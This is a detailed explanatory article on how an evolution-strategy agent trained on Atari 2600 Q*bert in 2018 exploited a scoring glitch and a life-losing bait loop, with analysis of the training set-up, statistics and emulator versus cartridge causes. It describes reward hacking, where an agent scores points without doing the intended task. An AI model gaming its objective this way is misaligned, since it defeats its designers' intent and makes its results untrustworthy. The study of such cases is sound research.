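# The Q*bert score glitch found by an evolution strategy in 2018

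## Q*bert on the Atari 2600 and how a program plays it

In February 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg reported in *Back to Basics* that a program they had trained to play the video game Q*bert had found a way to collect nearly a million points on a round it had already finished. They wrote that the game did not move on to the next round, the cubes began to blink, and the score kept climbing. They called this an in-game bug and said they did not know its cause.

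The evolution strategy trains a player by making many random variants of it, keeping the ones that score best and averaging them into the next player. The player is not given the rules. Whether "in-game bug" is the right name for what it found depends on what Q*bert should do at the end of a round and on which program was at fault, because several programs run between the cartridge and the player. "End-of-round glitch" is more cautious because it doesn't specify the cause.

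### The rules of the game

The player steers Q*bert, a creature that hops diagonally from cube to cube on a pyramid. Hopping onto a cube changes the colour of its top. The aim is to turn every top the same "destination" colour, which ends the round. According to Atari's *Q*bert* manual for the 1987 reissue of the Atari 2600 cartridge, a player who still has a Q*bert left then earns points and moves on to a new pyramid with a new destination colour.

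The game has five levels of four rounds each, and the levels differ in how hops change the cubes' colours. In level 1, a single hop brings a cube to its destination colour, and later hops don't change it. Level 2 requires two hops per cube. In level 3, a second hop undoes the first, so the player has to plan a route. Levels 4 and 5 also require two hops, but a third sets the cube back to the intermediate colour in level 4 and to the original colour in level 5. A player who completes all twenty rounds repeats level 5.

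The glitch occurs in the easiest part of this scheme. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent (the program playing the game) completed the first level and that the game then did not advance to the second round. In the manual's terms, "the first level" must mean round 1 of level 1. In that round a finished cube stays finished, and hopping earns points only when it changes a cube to its destination colour, so hopping on a completed pyramid should earn nothing.

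Several creatures get in Q*bert's way. Red balls roll down the pyramid and squash him if they hit him. A purple ball rolls to the bottom and hatches Coily, a snake that chases him around the cubes. Sam does not harm him directly but changes cubes back to their original colours, and Q*bert stops him by running into him. Touching the green ball freezes every other creature for a few seconds. Q*bert can also escape Coily by jumping onto a flying disc, which carries him to the top cube. If he jumps just before Coily reaches him, the snake follows him over the edge and falls.

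The player starts with four lives, each a new Q*bert. The next Q*bert appears on the top cube after a fall from the pyramid, or where the last one stood if he was squashed. According to Atari's manual, the player gets an extra Q*bert after the first five rounds and another after every four rounds after that, so extra lives depend on rounds completed and not on points. In Parker Brothers' manual for another home version, the player earns an extra Q*bert at 6,000 points and then one every 12,000. This difference matters for the agent's other habit, the baiting loop, in which it jumped off the pyramid so that Coily would follow and die, because the Freiburg authors wrote that the points for the kill were enough to earn back the lost life.

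### The arcade game and the 2600 port

Warren Davis designed and programmed Q*bert, which Gottlieb released as an arcade game in 1982. The agent played the port, a version rewritten for the Atari 2600 home console, which Parker Brothers published in 1983. Arcade History's *Q*bert [Model PB5360]* entry credits the port's program to Dave Hampton and its graphics to Tom Sloper. It also lists the differences from the arcade game: the pyramid has six rows instead of seven, three of the arcade creatures (Ugg, Wrong Way and Slick) are missing, and changing a cube to an intermediate colour earns no points.

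The round bonus also differs by a lot. The table compares the values in Atari's 2600 manual with the arcade values on Pixelated Arcade's *Q*bert* page.

| Event | Atari 2600 | Arcade |
|---|---|---|
| Cube reaches destination colour | 25 | 25 |
| Cube reaches intermediate colour | 0 | 15 |
| Q*bert catches the green ball | 100 | 100 |
| Q*bert catches Sam (or Slick, arcade only) | 300 | 300 |
| Q*bert lures Coily off the pyramid | 500 | 500 |
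| Round completed | 3,100 | 750 + 250 × round number |
| Each disc left over at the end of a round | none listed | 50 |

The six rows contain 21 cubes, so a first round on the 2600 with no creatures caught scores 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, most of it from the bonus. At that rate a player would need about 275 rounds to reach a million points, but the agent got close to a million after completing one round.

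Hampton had to write a new program for very different hardware. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Hampton* (2020), he recalls that Atari considered the port impossible. A 2600 program has to produce the television's synchronising pulses itself, and his had to fit in a 4-kilobyte cartridge. He left out the synchronising step at the end of each picture line, which by his account saved three bytes a line, and counted the processor's cycles by hand so that every line took exactly the right time. This meant he couldn't use conditional branches in those stretches of code, and a single mistake made the whole picture lose synchronisation.

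Hampton was speaking in 2019 about work some 36 years old, and he admits to being hazy about the sales figures, but he is specific about the technique. A program timed by hand and squeezed into 4 kilobytes could plausibly contain an overlooked fault, though nothing in his account points to one in the scoring or in the end of a round. His account does imply that a bug in the arcade game would not be evidence of one in the port. It also suggests that the cartridge is hard to emulate, since the program relies on exact timing.

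### From the cartridge to the reward

The agent played Hampton's original program on Stella, an emulator. Stella is software that imitates the Atari 2600 so that its games can run on a modern computer. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012).

That paper introduced the research software of the same name, usually shortened to ALE, which wraps Stella so that a learning program can use it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes each step. The learner picks a joystick move, and a part of ALE called the game layer checks it and passes it to Stella. Stella carries out the move and sends back the new screen and the contents of the console's memory. The game layer works out the score from these and turns it into a reward, the number the learner tries to maximize.

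A human player reads the score off the screen, but ALE has to extract it from memory, and every game stores it differently. According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), ALE therefore needs specific code for each game to read the score and recognise when an episode (one complete play of the game) has ended. The code for Q*bert could contain mistakes of its own.

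The Freiburg team used the Atari games in Gym, a toolkit that gathers many test problems for learning programs in one package and is described in *OpenAI Gym* (2016). The Farama Foundation's *FAQ* for ALE explains that Gym's Atari environments are built on ALE and only give programmers a different set of commands for it. The foundation's *Qbert* page lists five variants of the Q*bert environment. In some of them, the software ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous move. *Back to Basics* names Gym but not the variant the team used.

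The same page lists six possible moves for Q*bert: do nothing, press the button, up, right, left and down. The list has no diagonals, even though Q*bert hops diagonally, because the player holds the joystick turned 45 degrees, according to Atari's manual. Each diagonal hop on the screen therefore matches one of the stick's four main directions.

The agent received a simplified version of the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues took every fourth frame and merged it with the one before it to remove the flicker that old Atari games produce. They converted the result to greyscale, so the agent had only brightness to distinguish the colours that the game depends on. They then shrank the image to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four such images so that movement would be visible. A neural network called the policy network took this stack as input and gave each possible move a value. The agent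 made the move with the highest value and held it until the next decision.

The reward is the change in the score. If s(t) is the score at step t, the reward at that step is

r(t) = s(t) − s(t−1).

The changes in score over an episode of T steps add up to s(T) − s(0), which is the final score because the game starts at zero. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) names this sum as the primary measure of an agent's performance. The evolution strategy in Freiburg played an episode with each variant of the network and ranked the variants by final score alone. It could not distinguish points earned by turning cubes from points added by a malfunctioning counter, and no other signal in the set-up could have indicated that a round should have ended.

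According to the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017), an episode ends when the game is over, usually because the player has lost the last life, or when it reaches a maximum number of frames, which the user can set. Some researchers also end a training episode at the first lost life. The Freiburg team did not, because they wanted the agent to be able to learn behaviour that spans several lives. They did set a time limit, which kept the score near a million in the end-of-round glitch.

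### Where a fault could sit

"Bug" can mean at least three things here. A *game bug* is a fault in the game's own program, in this case the code on Hampton's cartridge. The emulator runs that code unchanged, so the fault appears both in research software and on a 1983 console. An *emulator bug* is a fault in Stella's imitation of the console, and the original machine does not have it. An *interface bug* is a fault in the ALE or Gym code that reads the score, the lives or the end of the game from the emulator.

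An interface bug is perhaps the easiest of these to rule out. Code that only reads the score can give the learner a wrong number, but it cannot make the cubes blink or keep the next pyramid from appearing. If the screen shows the odd behaviour and a rising score, a misreading by ALE is not enough to explain it.

Separating a game bug from an emulator bug is harder, because the two look the same from inside the research software. Glitch City Wiki's *Emulator behavior differences* page, which is mostly about the Game Boy, explains that most emulators are built only to be good enough for playing games, and that even more ambitious ones have trouble reproducing the intricacies of the hardware. The obvious check is to replay the exact sequence of moves on a real console. This looks feasible in principle because, as Machado and colleagues point out, the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so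 the same moves from the same starting state give the same game.

*Published movies that rely on emulator errors* is a discussion on TASVideos, a forum for people who make record-setting runs on emulators. One participant suggests having a machine replay a suspect run on a real Sega Genesis. Another replies that small timing differences would probably throw the replay out of step before it reached the glitch. If the glitch appears on the original hardware, then, the emulator did not cause it, but a failed replay is inconclusive because the emulator may be at fault or the replay may have drifted.

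A *strategy*, by contrast, does not require a fault in any layer. It consists of the moves the policy network chooses, and the game responds to them according to its rules, however strange the result looks to a human player. Some months before the Freiburg paper, Machado and colleagues had warned that in some Atari games an agent can get the highest score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what people would regard as the point of the game.

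*Specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that its designers did not intend. The term covers both exploiting bugs and using unintended strategies that don't rely on a bug.

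## The Freiburg experiment and what its authors reported

Chrabaszcz and colleagues came across the glitch while testing whether a search method from the 1970s could play Atari games as well as a much newer one. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI had trained Atari players with an evolution strategy and shown that it could compete with reinforcement learning, the more usual approach, in which a program adjusts its neural network according to the rewards that follow its moves. OpenAI's method came from a specialised family called natural evolution strategies. The Freiburg team asked whether its success depended on this specialised approach or whether a simpler evolution strategy would work as well.

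They picked eight games of varying difficulty: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They counted Q*bert among the complex ones. OpenAI had not published its program for Atari games, so the team wrote its own version, with advice from Salimans over email. They gave both methods the same computing time.

Each method had three training runs per game. The team sorted each method's runs by score and compared best with best, second with second and third with third. Of the 24 comparisons, the plain 1970s method did significantly better in nine and significantly worse in seven, and the other eight showed no significant difference. These results answered the team's question by showing that the method was competitive. The July 2018 version of the paper lists the discovery of bugs among its contributions, but the team did not design any part of the experiment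 to find them.

### How Canonical ES works

The team calls the plain method Canonical ES. It treats the policy network as a list of about 1.7 million numbers, the network's parameters, which determine what move the network makes for a given screen. The list starts out random, and the method then repeats four steps.

1. It makes 798 variants of the current list θ. Variant i is θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of 1.7 million random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mutation step size σ sets how far the variants stray from θ.
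2. Each variant plays one episode, and the method records its final score.
3. It sorts the variants by score, keeps the best 50 and discards the rest.
4. It moves θ towards the 50 survivors, with more weight on the better ones:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ belongs to the best variant, ε₂ to the second best, and so on. If μ is the number of survivors, the weight of the variant in place i is

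wᵢ = (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i) / Σⱼ (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j), with j running from 1 to μ.

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. For 50 survivors it comes to about 47.6, which gives the following shares.

| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | 25th | 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The formula uses a variant's rank, not its score, so the variant that comes first gets 8.2% whether it scores a million points or beats the runner-up by only 25, the value of a single cube.

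This limits the effect of one lucky game. Two lists of 1.7 million independent random numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so the other 49 survivors have little effect on movement towards the winner, and θ moves roughly 8% of the way there. The effect is larger when several variants find the same trick, because they then take the top places together. Two would have a combined 15% of the weight, and ten would have about half.

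The team gave a similar account to the news site The Register, in remarks quoted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert*. The agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. The researchers suspected that one variant then ran into the bug, far outscored the others and received the highest weight, which slowly moved the network to a region where more and more variants ran into the bug. The formula supports their description of the move as slow, and under it the size of the score mattered only because it guaranteed first place. Their account is a reconstruction, since the paper does not trace the moment in the training run when this happened.

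In step 2, each variant plays only one episode per round of selection, so a variant that triggers the glitch in one game out of four still comes first whenever it succeeds in that episode. Over many rounds, selection should favour variants that succeed more often, but a network can rank first long before it triggers the glitch reliably.

OpenAI's method also ranks the variants. It tries each random change in both directions, combines all the variants using weights that fall evenly from best to worst, and passes the result to a separate optimisation routine. A single top variant has less influence than in Canonical ES.

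### The settings

The network has the same structure as DQN, the Atari player that Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2015, except for a different activation function and added normalisation layers. Before training, the software played the game with random moves and saved 128 screens as a fixed reference for those layers. This was meant to make the network's output more sensitive to small changes in its parameters, so that the variants would behave differently.

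Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave each training run 400 processors for ten hours. One processor only tested the current network, and the other 399 evaluated two variants each, for a total of 798. They label these runs "5 hours" because 800 processors could have done the same work in half the time. They tried six values for the number of survivors, from 10 to 400. The best value differed from game to game, but they settled on 50 for all of them.

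They had also started with a standard procedure for adjusting σ during training, but dropped it from the description because a run had time for a few thousand updates at most, and σ hardly changed over so few. Although this is a small number of updates for a network of this size, it involves many games. A thousand updates would mean nearly 800,000 episodes of Q*bert, so even a rare accident had many chances to occur.

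Episodes could last up to 25,000 steps. If each step is one decision, held for four frames, that is about 28 minutes of play at the console's 60 frames a second. A score close to a million would then average nearly 40 points per decision over a full-length episode, more than the agent would earn by turning a new cube with every hop.

The Freiburg team kept the maximum episode length fixed, whereas OpenAI had adjusted it during training. The team believed this difference mainly explained why their copy of OpenAI's method did not exactly match the published scores, since a fixed limit steers the search from the start towards players that do well in long games. Both of the odd Q*bert behaviours do well in long games because each is a loop that earns more points the longer the episode lasts.

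The team also left the rewards unclipped. Researchers often cap every reward at one point, which makes it easier to learn games with very different scoring using the same settings. With clipping, luring Coily off the pyramid would have counted the same as turning a cube, even though it earns 20 times as many points. The authors noticed the effect of unclipped rewards in other games. In Space Invaders, the mother ship appears only occasionally, and their best agent hit it every time. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and killed them for points, but it could not detect when the invincibility had run out.

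Finally, an episode continued after a lost life, which may have mattered for the end-of-round glitch. In the AtariAge forum thread *ai beats qbert in all new way*, started by LS650 (2018), a player called Atariboy wrote that the published video shows the agent quickly losing three Q*berts by jumping off the bottom row, then finishing the first pyramid on its last life. The paper does not mention these lost lives. If this description is right, the agent could not have reached the glitch this way in training that stopped at the first lost life.

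### The February account

The Q*bert passage is in the part of the paper where the team describes how the trained agents played. Most of that part is about failures. In Seaquest, for example, the agent dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and died because it did not respond to the falling oxygen supply. The team interpreted this as a local optimum, a solution that beats everything close to it and so traps the search, although much better solutions exist further away.

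They reported two behaviours in Q*bert that they considered particularly interesting. In the first, the baiting loop, the agent collected some points at the start and then, instead of finishing the level, only lured the enemy over the edge. According to the February version of the paper, the agent lost a life with each jump but earned it back with the points for the kill. The authors did not call this a bug.

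The researchers called the second behaviour an "in-game bug". After completing the first level, the agent began to jump from cube to cube "in what seems to be a random manner". The round then failed to end, "for a reason unknown to us", and the cubes blinked while the score rose to nearly a million. The network could not always do this. In 22 of 30 test episodes, which used the same network parameters but different starting conditions, it got a low score.

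The phrase "seems to be" in the February text leaves open how much the jumping mattered. The agent may have been doing something necessary to keep the points coming, or the counter may have been running by itself while the network made arbitrary moves in response to screens it had hardly ever seen. The authors could have tested this by stopping the agent once the cubes began to blink and watching the score, but they report no such trial.

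### What changed by July

Chrabaszcz and colleagues published the final version in July 2018 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). They had rewritten the Q*bert passage, changing their account of both behaviours.

| Point | February 2018 | July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the baiting loop | An interesting solution | A "known bug" |
| Life lost in the baiting loop | Yes, and the points earn it back | The game does not count it as lost |
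| Status of the end-of-round glitch | An in-game bug | A "previously unknown" bug |
| Its cause | Unknown | Unknown |
| What comes before the blinking | Completed level, then seemingly random jumps | A sequence of actions that completes the level |
| Points gained | Close to 1 million | A "huge amount" |
| Failed attempts | 22 of 30 episodes | No count in the passage |
| Original console | Not mentioned | Reproduced there, with a link |

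The February and July versions give contradictory explanations of the baiting loop. In the February version, the agent lost a life with each kill and then regained it. In the July version, it lost no life because "for some unknown reason" the game did not register the death. The July explanation fits the cartridge better because, according to Atari's manual, players gain extra lives by completing rounds, and an agent in this loop completes none.

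The term "known bug" may be slightly inaccurate, however. The fan reference site Atari Compendium describes a glitch in which Q*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life, and credits it to a player named Tom E. Swingle. It lists the Freiburg agent's jump separately, as a similar glitch that starts from a different cube and goes to the left.

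For the end-of-round glitch, the authors shifted their focus from what the agent did after completing the pyramid to how it completed it. A figure caption in the July version describes the game as failing to advance after the agent has solved the first level "in a specific sequence", which reads like a claim about what triggers the glitch. The paper contains no experiment that would support this claim, such as completing the pyramid in the same order with different timing, or in another order with the same final hop. The team had one network that produced the glitch only some of the time.

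The July version also omits the count of 22 failures, and its paragraph about the glitch no longer mentions that the agent usually missed it. Readers can still infer that the behaviour was unreliable from the results table, which gives the run an average of 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, and from a warning that many of the trained networks score very differently from one starting condition to another.

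### The evidence behind the word "bug"

The term "in-game bug" implies that something malfunctioned and that the fault lies in the game rather than the emulator. Given the rules of the game, the recording supports the first claim well. The second needs evidence from outside the research software, and the February version includes none.

The team's evidence came from watching the agent play and running the trained network 30 times. The repeated runs show that the glitch was not a one-off, but they don't help locate the fault. All 30 used the same interface and emulator, Stella, and a fault in Stella could recur as regularly as one in the cartridge.

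The authors do not report playing the game on a console, running the agent on another emulator or a different version of Stella, or examining the cartridge's code or the console's memory while the cubes blinked. Trying a second version of Stella might have been the easiest of these checks. In another AtariAge thread, *qbert infinite points*, begun by mckafka99 (2018), stephena wrote that as far as he knew, the Arcade Learning Environment used an old version of the emulator, something like 3.x. If the glitch had disappeared on a newer version, the emulator would have become the most likely cause. If it had persisted, the case for a bug in the game would have been somewhat stronger, though two versions of the same program can share a mistake.

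None of this is unusual for a paper comparing two search methods. The team needed scores, and the scores were valid under the benchmark's rules whichever program was at fault. But it means the "in-game" part of the label was an assumption in February.

In the July version of the paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues added that the glitch "has since been reproduced on the original Atari console" and linked to a demonstration. They do not say who reproduced it or how. The most likely candidate is a player called gsampson35. In posts on 28 March and 2 April 2018, between the two versions of the paper, he reported in the thread begun by mckafka99 that he had followed the agent's pattern on his own console and put a video on YouTube. The reproduction bears directly on the question that the February version left open, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues cited a hobbyist's result and reported no console test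 of their own.

In remarks quoted by Alphr, the researchers said, "We do not know the precise conditions under which the bug appears." They thought it might appear only when the agent plays in a way that looks wasteful, for instance by losing time or even a life. If so, they argued, the bug would be extremely hard to find with standard reinforcement learning, which favours strategies that bring some reward quickly. Their guess fits Atariboy's description of an agent that threw away three lives before finishing the pyramid, but a single recording can't show whether the lost lives were a condition of the glitch or just poor play that happened to come before it.

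Chrabaszcz's code repository, *Canonical ES Atari*, lets others investigate further, since it contains the trained network that finds the bug and a script that runs it. It also gives the Atari library version, 0.9.1, which anyone repeating the experiment would need. It links to a video of the glitch and to another in which the same attempt fails, and it labels the compilation of all eight games "Cherry picked solutions". The instructions for seeing the glitch are to rerun the script until it appears.

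## What the repeated evaluation runs show

After training, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each network on 30 episodes of Q*bert. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary around the average. They ranked the runs separately in each column, so a row may not show the same run at one hour and five hours.

| Place | OpenAI's ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 1 hour | OpenAI's ES, 5 hours | Canonical ES, 5 hours |
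|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8,275 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| 2nd | 1,400 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| 3rd | 1,250 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

No network shows the glitch after one hour of training, and only one of the six does after five hours. A single episode of nearly a million points would add more than 30,000 to an average over 30 episodes, so the other two Canonical ES networks can't have triggered it even once in their tests. Three training runs, with one success, are too few to tell how often the method finds the glitch.

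### Two groups of scores

The average of 263,242 doesn't describe a typical game, because 22 of the 30 episodes ended with a low score and the other eight with a very high one. The paper does not list the individual scores, but the average and the standard deviation allow an estimate if the scores formed two tight groups. Call the low score L and the high score H:

average = (22L + 8H) / 30

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(22/30 × 8/30) ≈ 0.442 × (H − L)

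Solving the second equation gives a gap of about 979,000 points between the groups. The first equation then gives about 2,100 for the low episodes and 981,000 for the high ones. These estimates assume that the team divided by 30 when calculating the standard deviation. Many researchers divide by one less than the number of observations, which here is 29, and that would change the estimates to about 6,500 and 969,000.

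The second-placed network's results suggest that the team did divide by 30 when calculating the standard deviation. All the points listed in Atari's manual are multiples of 25. Thirty such scores can produce 16,673.3 ± 6.2 only if 28 games ended at 16,675 and two at 16,650, a difference of one cube, and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by 30. These calculations use the published figures but do not appear in the paper.

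The weak point is the assumption that scores varied little within each group, because any spread brings the groups' averages closer together. If the eight high scores had a standard deviation of about 90,000, for example, the low episodes would average roughly 3,600 points, about the value of one completed round. The figures therefore don't show whether the agent usually failed before or after finishing the first pyramid. But since a score can't be negative, the eight high episodes cannot have averaged more than about 987,000, however much they varied.

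### The average and the ranks disagree

The best Canonical ES network had an average score about twenty times that of the best network trained with OpenAI's method. But the network trained with OpenAI's method scored 12,775 in every episode, which was probably more than the Canonical ES network scored in 22 of its 30 episodes.

The team compared such sets of scores with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences. The test pairs every episode of one network with every episode of the other, giving 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, and counts how often each network has the higher score. If all 22 low episodes fell below 12,775, Canonical ES has the higher score in only the 8 × 30 = 240 pairs that involve one of its high episodes, and the lower score in the other 660. If the networks did not differ, each would be expected to have the higher score in 450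 pairs.

After correcting for tied scores, this gives z ≈ −3.3, so the result is 3.3 standard deviations from an even split, in favor of OpenAI's method. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. The difference would still be significant at the paper's 5% threshold even if one or two of the low episodes had beaten 12,775.

According to the caption of the results table, bold marks the better score in each pair and blue marks a significant difference. Neither mark shows which algorithm the test favored, so a row like this one could have both and look like a clear win for Canonical ES. The paper also doesn't state whether it used the averages or the ranks to decide the winner in its count of nine significant wins and seven losses.

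The average is the right measure for total points over many games, while the ranks are better for predicting which network will win a single game. For the end-of-round glitch, the count of eight successes and 22 failures is more informative than either.

### Nearly the same game thirty times

The team varied the episodes with no-op starts, in which the software makes a random number of idle moves, here up to 30, before the network takes over. Without them, all 30 episodes would have been identical, because neither the game nor the network adds any randomness.

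Idle moves seem to add very little variation to Q*bert games. Nine of the twelve entries in the table have a standard deviation of zero, so those networks got exactly the same score 30 times. This also suggests that the team used a variant of the environment that added no randomness during play. If the software had repeated or delayed moves at random, even one network would have been very unlikely to get 30 equal scores.

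The 30 episodes are therefore not 30 independent trials. If the software draws a number from 0 to 30 each time, 30 draws will contain only about 19 different numbers on average, and the other episodes will be exact repeats. Running one episode for each of the 31 numbers would have produced a complete list of the starts that lead to the glitch. A pattern in that list, such as the glitch occurring at every fourth number, could have been a clue to the cause, since the network chooses a move every four frames.

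If each idle move lasts one frame, 30 of them take half a second. A shift of that size could make the difference between nearly a million points and a few thousand for the glitch network, which suggests that exact timing matters. The Atari Compendium also supports this, noting that the round ends normally when the agent's moves are repeated, and that the difference is "a slight pause" before the first jump after the pyramid is complete.

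The agent may also have failed because a different start shows the network different screens, which could lead it to choose different moves long before the pyramid is complete. A low score could therefore mean either that the agent made the right moves at the wrong moment or that it never made them. A log of the moves in all 30 episodes would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't include one.

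The failures also don't show that the behaviour was a bug, since a network using a legitimate strategy can fail too. In Breakout, the same team's best network learned to open a hole in the brick wall and send the ball through it, a well-known and legitimate strategy. It scored 105.7 ± 158, so its scores varied almost as much relative to their average as the glitch network's did. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it quickly lost from some starts.

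A bug can also be reliable. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe what they call an emulator bug that leaves a game stuck forever, even after more than 20 hours of random moves. The bug happened consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge. How often a behaviour succeeds depends on how hard it is to trigger, whether it is a bug or a fair move.

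### What sticky actions would test

No-op starts change only the beginning of a game. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can still exploit bugs with a "perfectly timed sequence of actions", and they give Q*bert as an example, citing a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. They don't describe the bug, so it is unclear whether it is the one the Freiburg agent found.

The proposed remedy is sticky actions, which are built into some of the Q*bert environments and randomly repeat the agent's previous action throughout the game. The chance of a repeat, usually 25%, applies at every frame, but the agent can choose a different action at the next one, so most delays are short. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page for ALE, the option has been on by default since version 0.5.0.

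Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions on the Brute, a program that searches for good sequences of moves and replays them. In the game Asterix, its average score fell from 6,909 to 308. The average score of DQN, which chooses its moves from the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions hurt a program that depends on an exact sequence far more than one that can respond to what happens.

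The same test on the published Freiburg network would show how much the glitch depends on exact timing. If triggering it required twenty changes of move, each at exactly the right frame, the chance of all twenty taking effect on time would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and the glitch would almost disappear. If the agent still triggered it in about a quarter of its games, exact timing could not be essential.

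A drop in the success rate would be harder to interpret, because a single wrong move can send Q*bert off the pyramid and the agent might die before finishing the round. An experimenter could avoid this by turning on sticky actions only after the last cube has changed colour. If the glitch then became rare, the timing of the jumps after that point would be the likely reason. The test still couldn't separate a bug in the game from a bug in the emulator, Stella, since sticky actions change only the moves it receives.

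### A time limit or a full counter

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the score came "close to 1 million for our episode time limit", which implies that a longer episode would have brought more points. But a six-digit counter can't go above 999,999, so the way the game stores its score may partly explain the number.

In the copy of ALE's code in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a helper function for scores reads each byte of memory as two decimal digits. Three bytes therefore hold six digits, up to 999,999. When a counter of this kind passes its maximum, it returns to zero, and ALE registers a huge loss.

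This has also happened in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, where Toromanoff and colleagues found that the software gave a reward of minus one million when the score reached a million. Their agent played Asterix almost perfectly, but its reported scores rose to a million and then fell to random values between zero and a million. They don't name Q*bert among the affected games, but this is little evidence that it was unaffected unless their agents reached a million points in it.

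The Atari Compendium lists a much lower limit for Q*bert, with the counter rolling over at 100,000. This seems inconsistent with the Freiburg scores. If ALE had read only five digits, each rollover would have subtracted 100,000 points from the agent's total, and no episode could have ended above 99,999. Either ALE reads at least six digits or its Q*bert code corrects for the rollover. The Compendium's figure may refer to the digits shown on the screen, or it may be a mistake.

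The time limit explains the published figures better than repeated rollovers do. If all 22 low episodes stayed below 12,775, the eight high ones must have averaged at least 952,000. If scores had rolled over at random moments, they would be scattered, as they were in Asterix, and their average would be nearer half a million. A steady gain of about 39 points per decision would bring every successful episode to about the same total after 25,000 steps. Under the five-minute limit that Machado and colleagues used, the same agent would have scored at most about 177,000.

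The counter could still have influenced the search. If it has six digits, the score of a variant that passed a million in training would have dropped to near zero, and the variant would not have been selected. Selection would then have favoured networks that started the glitch late enough to stay under a million. Some of the 22 low scores might belong to episodes that went slightly past a million, although the video of a failed attempt in Chrabaszcz's repository shows that at least some failures were real.

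Toromanoff and colleagues recommend watching for very large negative rewards, since none of the 61 games they tested normally gives a reward below −1,000. For the Freiburg network, raising the limit from 25,000 to 35,000 steps would be enough to show whether the score counter has six digits or seven. At the same scoring rate, a successful episode would end at about 370,000 with six digits and about 1.37 million with seven.

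## What players found on real consoles

The February paper did not establish whether the end-of-round glitch came from Hampton's cartridge or from Stella, the emulator that ran it. A hobbyist found an answer about a month later. Until then, most of what people said was opinion or memory, and the press gave some of it too much weight.

### What Warren Davis could and couldn't know

The best-known comment came from Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game. According to The Verge's article *A video game-playing AI beat Q*bert* (2018), the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the bug on Twitter, and the Wired reporter Tom Simonite tagged Davis to ask if he had seen it before. Davis replied that it "certainly doesn't look right" and that he didn't think the arcade version would behave the same way.

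The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reports that Davis was not familiar with the ported code. Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug*, writes that Davis felt he couldn't say much about any port, since he had made the original.

Davis knew how Q*bert is meant to work, so his reaction supports the view that something had malfunctioned, as does the manual. But he was no better placed than anyone else who had watched the clip to say whether the fault was in the cartridge or in Stella. His guess about the arcade game doesn't help either, because Hampton wrote a separate program for the 2600. Hampton was the person to ask, but neither the BBC nor Knight quotes him.

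In the quoted remark, Davis doesn't say where the fault lies, but other outlets attributed conflicting explanations to him. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reported that he confirmed the AI seemed to have found something unintended in the game, while eTeknix reported that he blamed a combination of the emulation software and the AI.

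### Why players suspected the emulator

Many people who knew the cartridge well didn't believe the glitch was a bug in the game. In the AtariAge thread started by LS650, Atariboy found it implausible that the agent had triggered something nobody had ever seen, and thought faulty emulation was more likely. He had seen similar problems on the AtGames Flashback, a modern machine with built-in Atari games. Battlezone once kept running on it after he lost his last life, with an invulnerable tank and a working score counter.

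The Battlezone example may not help his case. Toromanoff and colleagues, who found that BattleZone could get stuck forever in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), also blamed the emulator. If both reports describe the same fault, it occurs in two different imitations of the console, so the cartridge itself may be at fault. Atariboy doesn't mention trying the game on an original machine.

Tempest_2084 raised the same suspicion in the comments on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs in the Code* (2018). He said he had only watched the video, but thought it looked more like a bug in the emulation than in the game. He wrote that most players had played the 2600 version "to death" and had never seen anything like it.

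The strength of that argument depends on how often ordinary play meets the conditions for the glitch. A player who has just finished a pyramid has no reason to touch the joystick until the next one appears. If the glitch requires ending the round in a particular way and then making a particular move during that short interval, people could play for decades without seeing it. Supergun, another forum member who had played the cartridge heavily and never seen the effect, still thought a bug was possible. He pointed out that Montezuma's Revenge, another Parker Brothers game for the 2600, has a glitch in its treasure room that lets players run up their score.

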